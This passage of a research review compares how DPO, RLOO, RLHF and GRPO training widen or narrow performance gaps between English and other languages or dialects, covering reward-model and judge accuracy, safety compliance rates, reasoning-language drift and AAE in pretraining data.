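| English | 26.5 | 18.0 |
| Hindi | 25.5 | 36.0 |
| Romanian | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 27.5 |
| Vietnamese | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| Persian | 13.5 | 24.0 |
| French | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Greek | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 9.0 |
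| Spanish | −10.5 | 19.0 |

Chance explains much of the spread, since each figure has a standard error of about 6 points. Still, a weak start doesn't always prevent a large gain. Hindi gained the most under RLOO, even though the starting model scored lower in Hindi than in any of the 14 other languages in a multilingual version of MMLU.

However, a weak start may also make a gain look larger, because net wins compare a model with its own earlier version and poor replies are easier to beat. An 18-point gain in English and an 18-point gain in Hindi may not be equal improvements, so comparing gains across languages is only a rough measure of whether the gap widened. The MMLU scores don't have this problem, and on them the gap hardly changed. English led the average of the 14 other languages by 6.4 points before preference training, 6.4 after DPO and 6.0 after RLOO.

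### An English-trained reward model in other languages

*CroCo* tests whether a reward model trained only on English preferences can supply preference data for other languages. The researchers used two finished chat models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, had each chat model write 64 replies to every prompt, and scored the replies with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. In each pair, the preferred reply had the highest score, and the rejected reply had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average. They ran DPO on these pairs. For comparison, they ran SFT on the replies that came with the original prompts, translating them where necessary.

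The table shows how EuroLLM's scores changed on tests with known answers. The tests differ between languages, so the changes are more comparable than the scores. The last column is the change in English minus the average change in the other six languages.

| Training | English | Danish | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, English only | −0.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −2.7 | −4.7 | −1.6 | 1.7 |
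| SFT, seven languages | −3.9 | −8.5 | −3.8 | −4.8 | −6.6 | −9.9 | −6.5 | 2.8 |
| DPO, English only | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| DPO, seven languages | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

SFT hurt the other languages more than English, while DPO changed little in any of them. Tiny Aya's scores also barely moved under DPO, by 0.4 points in English and by 0.0 on average in the other languages. (The paper's text counts gains for Tiny Aya in 11 of 14 settings, but its table shows only 7.)

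The researchers also trained EuroLLM separately on DPO pairs in each language. The six languages other than English gained 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 from English-only pairs. But without Italian, which has only three tests and very unstable scores, the English-only pairs did slightly better. Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data, gained 0.2 to 0.5 points from the seven-language version.

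For open-ended requests, two judge models compared the DPO versions with the originals on 498 prompts per language. These are the win rates after adjusting for length, where 50% means no change:

| Chat model | Judge model | English | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| EuroLLM-9B | Magistral Small | 56.9% | 53.7% |
| Tiny Aya | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.5% | 61.9% |
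| Tiny Aya | Magistral Small | 47.4% | 52.5% |

For Tiny Aya, both judges' scores improved more in the other languages than in English, so the gap probably narrowed. For EuroLLM, the judges' scores differ on whether English or the other languages improved more, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Qwen3.6 is the more accurate judge on M-RewardBench, at 90.8% compared with Magistral's 78.9%. But the reward model that chose the training pairs also comes from the Qwen family, so Qwen3.6 may favor the same kinds of responses. Magistral is not from that family, and for both chat models its scores show smaller improvements in the other languages than Qwen3.6's do.

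The researchers conclude that the reward model ranks replies usefully in most languages. They infer this mainly from the improvement in the chat models, and did not measure how accurately the reward model ranks those models' replies in each language. On M-RewardBench, the reward model picks the better reply in 90% to 91% of pairs in Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and Qwen3.6 judged it better than the original in all four. No speaker of these languages checked the replies.

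The two experiments had different results when models learned from new replies during training. For Dang and colleagues' model, RLOO, which uses new replies, did better than DPO on most measures. In *CroCo*, an online version of DPO that scored new replies during training barely improved EuroLLM's Danish, while ordinary DPO raised it by about 0.6 points. *CroCo* tested the online version only in Danish, with 16 replies per prompt instead of 64, and treats the result as suggestive.

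### Fluency: can a poor judge train a good writer?

Judge models often write a language less well than the model they are supposed to improve. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in Norwegian. Their base model, NorMistral 11B, had extra pretraining on Norwegian text. They gave it a short round of SFT on 1,000 English conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. It wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a judge model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored their overall quality using an English reference answer. The scoring instructions did not target fluency. Instead of reinforcement learning, a second version used SFT on machine translations of the reference answers.

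Five native speakers compared the fluency of replies to 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the reinforcement learning version won 67.5% of comparisons against the SFT version and 91.8% against the judge model used to train it.

The researchers repeated the training with other judges and measured fluency with a scoring model:

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the model it trained |
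|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

Across all eight judges, the correlation between the two columns was only 0.07. The scoring model is itself a version of NorMistral, so it may favour NorMistral's style. But it agreed with the speakers' consensus in 85.5% of cases, slightly more often than the individual speakers did.

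Training on translated text reduced fluency more than using a poor judge did. When the researchers translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian for the first round of SFT, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. Fluency therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, and training on a model's own replies preserves it. A model can serve as the judge if it recognizes better answers, even if it can't write them.

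This may not hold in languages that judges understand poorly. Mistral Nemo answered 87.5% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. Samuel and colleagues also didn't measure English, so their results show how to keep replies fluent in a smaller language, but not whether its gap with English changed.

### Replies in the wrong language

After the English SFT round, the Norwegian model sometimes answered Norwegian prompts in English. Reinforcement learning corrected this within about 50 steps. According to the researchers, this correction accounts for most of the early rise in the fluency score, from 87.5 to around 93.

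Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in Raj and colleagues' model, which came to answer most Indian-language reading questions in English. Their rewards didn't penalize answering in English, whereas Mistral Nemo scored whole replies and could give English ones a lower score. This suggests that the reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself, although the two models differ in many other ways.

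DPO pairs can also teach a model which language to use. In the seven-language version of *CroCo*, some pairs contain replies in two different languages. The main runs used prompts in the language of the preferred reply. When the researchers switched the prompts to the language of the rejected reply, they in effect rewarded EuroLLM for answering in a language the user had not used. Its scores fell in six of the seven languages, by 1.4 points in English and 4.7 in French. Only Italian rose, by 7.3 points, which the researchers attributed to its few and variable tests. The five languages other than English and Italian lost 2.4 points on average, so their gap with English widened by 1 point.

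If the reward model favors one language, that bias also affects comparisons between replies in different languages. The bias appears small here. The average scores for EuroLLM's replies differed by at most 0.9 points across the seven languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. Zhou and colleagues found much larger differences between English and languages such as Greek and Hebrew, so mixing languages within pairs could be riskier in such cases.

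### DPO on right and wrong answers

DPO need not widen the gap between languages when every language has equally good labels. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained five models on multiple-choice knowledge questions that people had translated from English. SFT taught the models the right answer. DPO taught them to prefer the right answer to a random wrong one, so the preferences didn't depend on taste or a judge. Both methods were applied to 12 languages at once.

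The first three columns give English accuracy minus the average accuracy in the other languages, in percentage points. The last two show how much DPO raised accuracy.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gain in English | Gain in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14.4 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
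| Gemma 3 12B | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

DPO improved accuracy more than SFT did in every model, both in English and in the other languages. It narrowed the gap between English and the other languages in four models and left it unchanged in the fifth. DPO therefore does not always produce the English-heavy gains that Dang and colleagues found. But choosing the letter of a correct answer is a very different task from writing a helpful reply, and the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The researchers also left out Swahili and Yoruba because most of the models scored near chance in them, and Bengali because its long inputs exceeded their computers' memory.

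Liu and colleagues did train on Swahili in a separate experiment, using a method of their own that needs no correct answers. It trains a model to rank the possible answers to a question in the same order in two languages. A setting controls which language has to adapt to the other:

| Which language adapts | Change in English | Change in Swahili | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | −4.8 | 2.3 | −7.1 |
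| Mainly English | −11.7 | 0.2 | −11.9 |
| Mainly Swahili | slight rise | 4.2 | about −4 |

The setting that narrowed the gap most made the model much worse in English and barely helped Swahili speakers, who benefited most from the setting that narrowed the gap least.

### Safety training

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured how often models comply with harmful requests. They machine-translated an English dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, then trained Llama 2 7B on it with SFT and then RLHF. Their high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and their low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. GPT-4 classified each reply as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The table shows harmful replies as a percentage of the relevant ones.

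| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| After SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| After SFT and RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The researchers compare each trained model with the base model and conclude that RLHF helped high-resource languages but hardly helped low-resource ones. (The reductions they report for high-resource languages are 3 points too large, apparently because they subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.) But RLHF started from the SFT model, and replies in both groups were more harmful after RLHF than before it. SFT had widened the gap between the groups by 10 points, and RLHF narrowed it by about 1 point while undoing much of SFT's benefit.

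The reward model was part of the problem. It ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. By the 2*p* − 1 formula, its training signal was 0.27 in the high-resource languages and about zero in the low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues attribute both this failure and the weak effect of SFT to a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. They tested this by repeating SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, to 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones, so the gap remained 13.2 points. Bad translations are another possible cause. If the Kamba or Igbo training data was garbled, the chat model and the reward model would both have learned little from it, however good their pretraining.

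The harmful rates also leave out irrelevant replies, which affects the comparison. Llama 2 Chat gave relevant replies to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages, but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these averages by the harmful rates suggests that roughly 32% of all its replies were harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. By this count, users of low-resource languages got fewer harmful replies, but mainly because most of the replies they got were irrelevant. The gap in relevance grew from 8 points in the base model to 54 in Llama 2 Chat, though this increase reflects all of Meta's post-training, not just preference training.

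MPO, a 2025 method, aims to reduce the safety gap directly. The MPO paper reports a larger margin between the scores of safe and unsafe replies in English than in other languages, and the method trains the model to bring the other languages' margins closer to the English one. This addresses cases where the reward favours the safe reply, but too weakly. It assumes the model understands the other language well enough to tell the two replies apart.

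### Does SFT gain as much from more languages?

Training in several languages helps with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as preference training. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran SFT 220 times on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 base models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models learned either to solve mathematics problems or to call software tools, from examples in one to ten languages. Every language had translations of the same examples, and a program can check the answers to both tasks.

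The next table shows what happened when the researchers added one other language to English. These are median gains in percentage points over training on English alone:

| Task | English | The added language | Languages not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics | 3.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The gap between the added language and English narrowed by 8 points in tool calling and 5 in mathematics. For languages still missing from the training data, the gap narrowed slightly in tool calling but widened by about 2 points in mathematics, even though their scores rose. These figures are approximate because they are differences between medians. Adding a language also doubled the total amount of data, which may explain part of the gain in English. Dang and colleagues kept the total fixed at 50,000 examples in most of their comparisons, so their results are less open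 to this objection.

As the number of training languages grew, low-resource languages generally kept improving while high-resource ones levelled off, so the gap tended to narrow. Training data in the low-resource languages themselves remained important. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, accuracy was 8.9 points higher when the training data included the tested language. Going from one training language to ten was associated with an increase of only 3.6 points, after controlling for whether the tested language was included.

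Preference data may work in smaller amounts. Dang and colleagues saw an average net gain of 10 points or more outside English with about 2,200 examples per language in their smaller 23-language set. Changing a model's use of dialect took far more data, and Kou and colleagues saw a clear effect only with 60,000 dialect pairs.

### Judge models as the measure

Several of these results depend on judge models, and a judge that knows a language poorly can create the appearance of a widening gap. Suppose the trained model's reply is really better than the original in a share $w$ of comparisons, there are no ties, and the judge is right with probability $p$. The net win rate that the judge reports is then

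$$(2p-1)(2w-1)$$

If the true net win rate is 20 points in both English and another language, a judge that is right 90% of the time in English will produce a measured rate of 16 points. If it is right only 60% of the time in the other language, the measured rate there will be 4 points, and English will seem to have gained 12 points more.

This kind of error probably doesn't explain the DPO results in Dang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 Turbo judged about 83.5% of the non-English pairs on M-RewardBench correctly. At that accuracy, a true gain of 18.5 points would appear as about 12, but the average measured gain outside English was 2. With the same judge, the gains under RLOO were almost equal in English and the other languages. GPT-4 Turbo may be less accurate when comparing similar replies from two versions of one model, but its accuracy would have to be far lower in the other languages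 to produce the whole difference.

The error could change the conclusion in languages where judges are less accurate. At the 54.7% accuracy that Sheth and colleagues measured in Amharic, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 2. Small measured gains in such languages may mean that training failed, or only that the judge didn't detect the improvement.

Some errors are systematic. Dang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer replies. In their summarization test, the average length grew from 138 tokens to 234 after DPO and 171 after RLOO, so some of DPO's wins there may reflect length. A judge can also overlook clumsy wording that native speakers would notice, and so rate a model trained on translated text too highly.

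Of the experiments described here in detail, only the Norwegian one had native speakers judge the replies. The five speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 comparisons, for a total of 75 to 100 hours. A similar check in Irish or Maltese would take few hours compared with the roughly 8,000 GPU hours used for *CroCo*.

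## Reinforcement learning without preference judgments: a comparison case

Gaps between languages can also widen under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses neither annotators nor a learned reward model. In the largest experiment so far, training on English puzzles raised scores by 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili. Biased judges and weak reward models therefore can't be the only reason post-training widens gaps. But the same training in Swahili narrowed the gap, so the result depends heavily on the training language.

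### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each answer to a problem an advantage, calculated from the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers, $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* took the rewards from a learned reward model. In the RLVR version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a program gives a reward of 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one.

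Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73, so a right answer counts for more when right answers are rare.

Unlike many reward models, a program that compares numbers is about as accurate in Swahili as in English, as long as it can read local number formats such as decimal commas.

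### The training language decides which way the gap moves

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (*GRPO Beyond English*, 2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on 62 kinds of puzzle, including arithmetic, logic and games. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of 11 languages, and another copy on all 11 together. A program generated the puzzles in every language. Each kind of puzzle started easy and became harder once the model got more than 70% of recent answers right, which reduced the risk that a model weak in a language would fail every time and learn nothing.

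The table shows gains on new puzzles of the same kinds, averaged across the nine models. In all these runs, a correct answer earned extra reward if the model reasoned in English, whatever the language of the puzzle.

| Training language | Gain in English | Gain in Swahili | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| German | 23.8 | 19.4 | 4.4 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 32.2 | −11.8 |
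| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.1 |

Both languages improved in every run, so much of what the models learned carried over from one language to the other. The gap between them changed because each language improved more when the model was trained in it, and this extra gain was much larger for Swahili. English scores rose 5.5 points more with English training than with Swahili training (25.9 − 20.4), while Swahili scores rose 14.9 points more with Swahili training than with English training (32.2 − 17.3). Swahili speakers therefore miss out on more improvement when a developer trains only on English than English speakers do when the training is only in Swahili.

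English-only training widened the gap between English and each of the ten other languages by 3.0 to 8.6 points. Training on all 11 languages still widened the gap with Swahili slightly, perhaps because only about one puzzle in eleven was in Swahili.

The effects were in the same direction but smaller on kinds of puzzle the models had not trained on. English-only training raised English scores by 9.1 points and Swahili scores by 5.9, while Swahili-only training raised English scores by 6.0 points and Swahili scores by 7.4.

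Several of the nine models were chat models, whose developers may already have used preference judgments to train them. That training could have made them learn better from English. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a base model, and English-only training raised its English score by 37.3 points and its Swahili score by only 19.4. Its gap between the two languages widened more than the average for all nine models.

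### The starting model matters too

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, started from two base models and gave each one either SFT or GRPO on the same mathematics problems. These are the percentages of school-level problems that the models then solved, for the versions trained in English:

| Model | Training | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
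| Qwen 2.5 3B | none | 63.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SFT | 64.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | GRPO | 85.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | none | 29.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | SFT | 60.3 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | GRPO | 87.3 | 22.2 | 16.5 |

GRPO narrowed Qwen's gap between English and Bengali by 24 points and widened its gap between English and Swahili by 20. In SmolLM3, both gaps widened by more than 40 points. The average gap between English and the other nine languages fell from 35 points to 26 in Qwen and rose from 11 to 25 in SmolLM3.

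The training problems and the reward were the same for both models, so the difference probably comes from what each model had already learned. Qwen's base model may have been far better at Bengali than its 1.2% score suggests, because even SFT on English solutions raised that score to 26.2%. The base model may have scored low because it did not give answers in the expected form. Neither method raised Qwen's Swahili score above 10%, which suggests that its Swahili was weak before this training. If so, these results fit the view that gaps originate in the base model and that later training exposes or widens them.

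Training on English problems also didn't always give the best results, even in English. After training on German problems, Qwen scored 91.0% in English, 63.3% in Bengali and 15.9% in Swahili, all higher than after training on English problems. SmolLM3 did better in Bengali and Swahili with German training than with English training, but slightly worse in English.

Whether GRPO or DPO left the larger gap between languages also depended on the model. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to reward answers for similarity to a reference answer, which needs no preference judgments but is less exact than a correctness check. On a mathematics test, languages in the training data led languages outside it by 23.9 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B before training, 22.7 after DPO and 30.5 after GRPO. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lead was 15.0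 points before training, 13.2 after DPO and 10.1 after GRPO.

### Narrower gaps that help nobody

Training a model in one language sometimes made it worse in others. Dobler and colleagues tested their models on nine other kinds of task, such as finding anagrams and spelling words backwards, most of which contained a lot of English text. After Swahili-only training, Qwen3-4B scored 19.2 points lower on the English versions and 6.6 points higher on the Swahili ones. The gap between the two languages narrowed by almost 26 points, but about three quarters of that came from the drop in English. Telugu-only training also lowered the English score, by 13.6 points, while training on all 11 languages raised it by 4.5.

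The damage was worse on difficult mathematics. These are the changes in Qwen3-4B's scores on the harder levels of a test called PolyMath:

| Training language | English | Swahili | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.7 | −0.7 | −6.0 |
| Swahili | −37.8 | −14.8 | −23.0 |
| All 11 languages | −36.2 | −20.0 | −16.2 |

All three versions have a narrower gap than the original model but are worse in both languages. A developer who tracked only the gap would choose the Swahili version, which lost the most in English. The problem didn't show up on easier tests. On school-level mathematics, the same version lost 0.2 points in English and gained 2.2 in Swahili.

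Dobler and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero. They note that a penalty might have reduced the damage but could also have limited the gains. They used the same settings for every model and ran each combination once, so some of the losses might disappear with more careful tuning.

### Why reasoning drifts into English

Models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning before answering, and rewarding correct answers can change the language they reason in. Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian problem eight times. It reasons in Ukrainian six times and is right twice, and reasons in English twice and is right both times. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. The average advantage is 1 for answers reasoned in English and −0.33 for those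 reasoned in Ukrainian. Training therefore moves the model towards reasoning in English, even though the program's checks on the answers don't depend on language.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed this drift in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, where they trained Llama 3.2 3B on Ukrainian problems. Ukrainian words fell to 0.3% of the model's reasoning, mostly between training steps 100 and 250. Over the whole run, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9% on Ukrainian problems but only from 80.2% to 80.8% on English ones, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 10. This helps people who need only the final number, but a Ukrainian pupil who wants to follow the reasoning can no longer read it in Ukrainian.

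Drift varied by model as well as by language. OLMo 2, whose training text was mostly English, switched almost entirely to English for all five languages tested. Llama kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese. Qwen 2.5 switched to English for Thai but not for Ukrainian, so the amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Harder problems made the drift worse. After training on school-level problems in Korean, Qwen 2.5 1.5B still used 94% Korean words. Adding harder problems cut that share to 14.5%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on the school-level test and from 27.1% to 46.7% on a harder one. If English reasoning helps most with hard problems, developers who train on harder material may see more of this drift.

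### Rewarding the user's language

To measure the consequences for users, Li and colleagues gave two released Qwen3 models 70 competition problems in English and ten other languages, with 16 attempts at each. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct and complete, with its reasoning in the requested language. Qwen3-4B solved an average of 17.9% of problems in the ten other languages and Qwen3-8B solved 15.4%, while both solved 92.9% in English.

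Those averages come almost entirely from Chinese and Russian. In each of the other eight languages, both models succeeded on at most 1.4% of problems. Ability was not the main obstacle, since the models correctly answered 84.3% and 89.0% of problems on average when the language of the reasoning didn't count. Swahili was an exception, because Qwen3-4B solved only 54.3% even by this looser standard.

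The researchers then took the version of Qwen3-4B that they had given SFT in six languages and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with one of two rewards. They used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second model and not from a group of answers. The table shows the results for single attempts, averaged over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian:

| Version | Correct | Reasoned in the requested language | Unfinished | Correct, complete and in the requested language |
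|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then RL, correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Then RL, correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Besides lowering accuracy, SFT made the model more likely to repeat itself until it reached the output limit, but only in the languages other than English. In English, unfinished attempts fell from 6.8% to 3.2%.

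Both kinds of reinforcement learning stopped the repetition, but neither improved accuracy. When rewarded only for correctness, the model went back to reasoning in English, and the share of fully successful attempts fell from 60.2% to 5.0%. The reward did not count whether the model reasoned in the user's language, which English speakers get automatically. The shift to English therefore happened without any annotator or reward model favoring it.

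The details of the language reward also mattered. Li and colleagues first used

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reasoning is in the requested language. A wrong answer in fluent Arabic could still earn 0.3, and wrong answers collected between 44% and 82% of all the reward at the steps the researchers recorded. They then switched to

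$$R = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

which pays nothing for a wrong answer in any language.

Over 16 attempts, the gap between English and the five other languages fell from 57 points in the released model to 10 after SFT and 4 after the final round of reinforcement learning. The final round narrowed the gap only because success fell further in English (from 94.3% to 85.7%) than in the other languages (from 84.6% to 81.7%). The measure also concerns the model's written reasoning. A Spanish speaker who reads only the final answer in Spanish may not notice that the reasoning was in English.

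### What it costs to reason in the user's language

In Park and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the model for using Ukrainian words kept 82% of the words in its reasoning Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 62.5%, so about half of the 17-point gain from ordinary GRPO was lost. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together had a similar effect, with 80% Ukrainian words and 63.5% accuracy.

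Dobler and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they compared rewarding models for reasoning in English with rewarding them for reasoning in the puzzle's language. In languages the models had trained on, English reasoning scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The loss was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili and much smaller in French, Chinese, Japanese and German, so a policy of always reasoning in the user's language would tend to widen the accuracy gap between languages.

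These averages may understate the losses. The researchers rewarded reasoning in a language only if the starting model already used it in at least 2.5% of attempts, which excluded the languages each model used least. For most of the finished Qwen3 models, this left only Chinese besides English. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) had found losses of ten points or more in some cases, with little or no training in the languages tested. Dobler and colleagues' longer training may explain much of the difference.

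Two other projects suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a measure of the language and script of the reasoning, much as Li and colleagues did in their final phase. Its two models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese, and the larger one's average score came within 1.2 points of an earlier version that had neither the reasoning format nor this language behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped using the user's language altogether. Adding a reward for consistent language fixed this without lowering accuracy.

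### From puzzles to conversation

All the RLVR experiments here use mathematics, logic or similar puzzles, where each problem has one right answer regardless of who asks. When someone asks for advice about a difficult boss, a good reply depends on their circumstances, and its wording usually matters more than the wording of a proof. Skill at arithmetic may also carry over between languages more easily than tact or humour. The size of the widening under RLVR is therefore a poor guide to the effect of preference fine-tuning on ordinary conversation.

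The experiments also can't show how much of the widening under preference fine-tuning comes from judges or reward models. A faulty reward model could add to a gap that would have widened anyway. English-only preference training produced both large and small differences between English and other languages, depending on the method, and the RLVR results vary just as much. To separate the causes, researchers could train copies of one SFT model on the same problems with checkable answers, in the same languages, using a correctness check for some copies and a learned reward model for others. Any extra widening in the second group would then come from the reward model.

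None of these studies covers dialects. The ReDial problems would allow a first test, since each has an AAE and an SAE version with the same correct answer. Researchers could run GRPO on SAE problems alone, on AAE problems alone and on a mixture, then test each model on new problems in both dialects. With only about 1,200 pairs, the test would be small, but it would show whether the training dialect affects results the way the training language does.

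## Measurements of base models: gaps present before preference training

Differences between some language varieties already exist in base models, before post-training. Nine base models assigned much lower probability to AAE text than to matching SAE text, and across about 90 languages, accuracy on a grammar test rose with the amount of text available online. Reward models also start with some of the biases of the language models they are built from. These findings are consistent with later stages inheriting their gaps. But the dialect measurements show only that a difference exists early, and some of the language evidence suggests that post-training widens inherited gaps.

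### AAE in the pretraining text

Very little pretraining text is in AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 12 mostly English collections used or intended for pretraining. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE in 11 of the collections, and 0.0009% in the other, a collection of educational pages.

Even these shares may be too high. AAE speakers checked a sample from one collection, C4, and found features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts in the higher-rated group without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names.

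Developers also filter out AAE at a higher rate than other text. C4 excludes pages containing any word on a block list, and counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed 37% of AAE documents but only 8% of all documents. Most of the 16 quality filters they tested were more likely to keep SAE than AAE.

In Dolma, one of the larger collections, a share of only 0.12% is still about 3.1 million documents. Some of these are song lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people would write to an assistant.

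### A higher cost for each token

Yang measured the pretraining loss of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on both versions of each ReDial problem to see how well base models predict AAE. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39.

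Loss was on average 0.56 nats per token higher on AAE text than on the matched SAE text, and the gap was between 0.47 and 0.66 nats in every model. Since $e^{-0.56}$ is about 0.57, the models gave a typical AAE token about 57% of the probability they gave a typical SAE token.

Some of this gap may come from the test. The SAE problems are from well-known public test sets, so the models may have seen many of them word for word during pretraining, which would make them easier to predict than the AAE speakers' newer, less widely copied rewrites. The possible difference in register between the two versions could also contribute to the gap.

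Higher loss on a dialect doesn't have to mean poorer understanding of it. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matches in six pretraining collections. All ten models tested had higher loss per token on the British forms, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. British English is prestigious, so a form can have higher loss simply because it is rarer. British spellings such as "colour" probably don't make a model much worse at tasks like arithmetic.

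### Is the tokenizer to blame?

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is an obvious possible cause of the gap. It stores common strings whole and splits rarer ones, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" becomes three. Yang compared AAE tweets with their SAE translations and found that tokenizers used about 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE.

If these splits caused the accuracy gap on ReDial, cutting both versions into single characters should narrow it. Yang tried this on nine chat models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

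So the way text is split when it is given to a trained model is probably not the main cause. The tokenizer could still have done harm during pretraining, because all nine models learned from text it had split unevenly. Testing this would require pretraining a model on characters from scratch.

Extra tokens are also a poor guide to difficulty in other dialects. When a program converted SAE into Indian and Singaporean English, the converted text had fewer tokens than the original. Yet its perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) was 4.0 times that of the SAE text for Indian English and 4.9 times for Singaporean English, compared with 3.1 times for AAE. The conversion may have dropped short, predictable words, leaving fewer tokens, each harder to guess.

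### Training updates and hidden states

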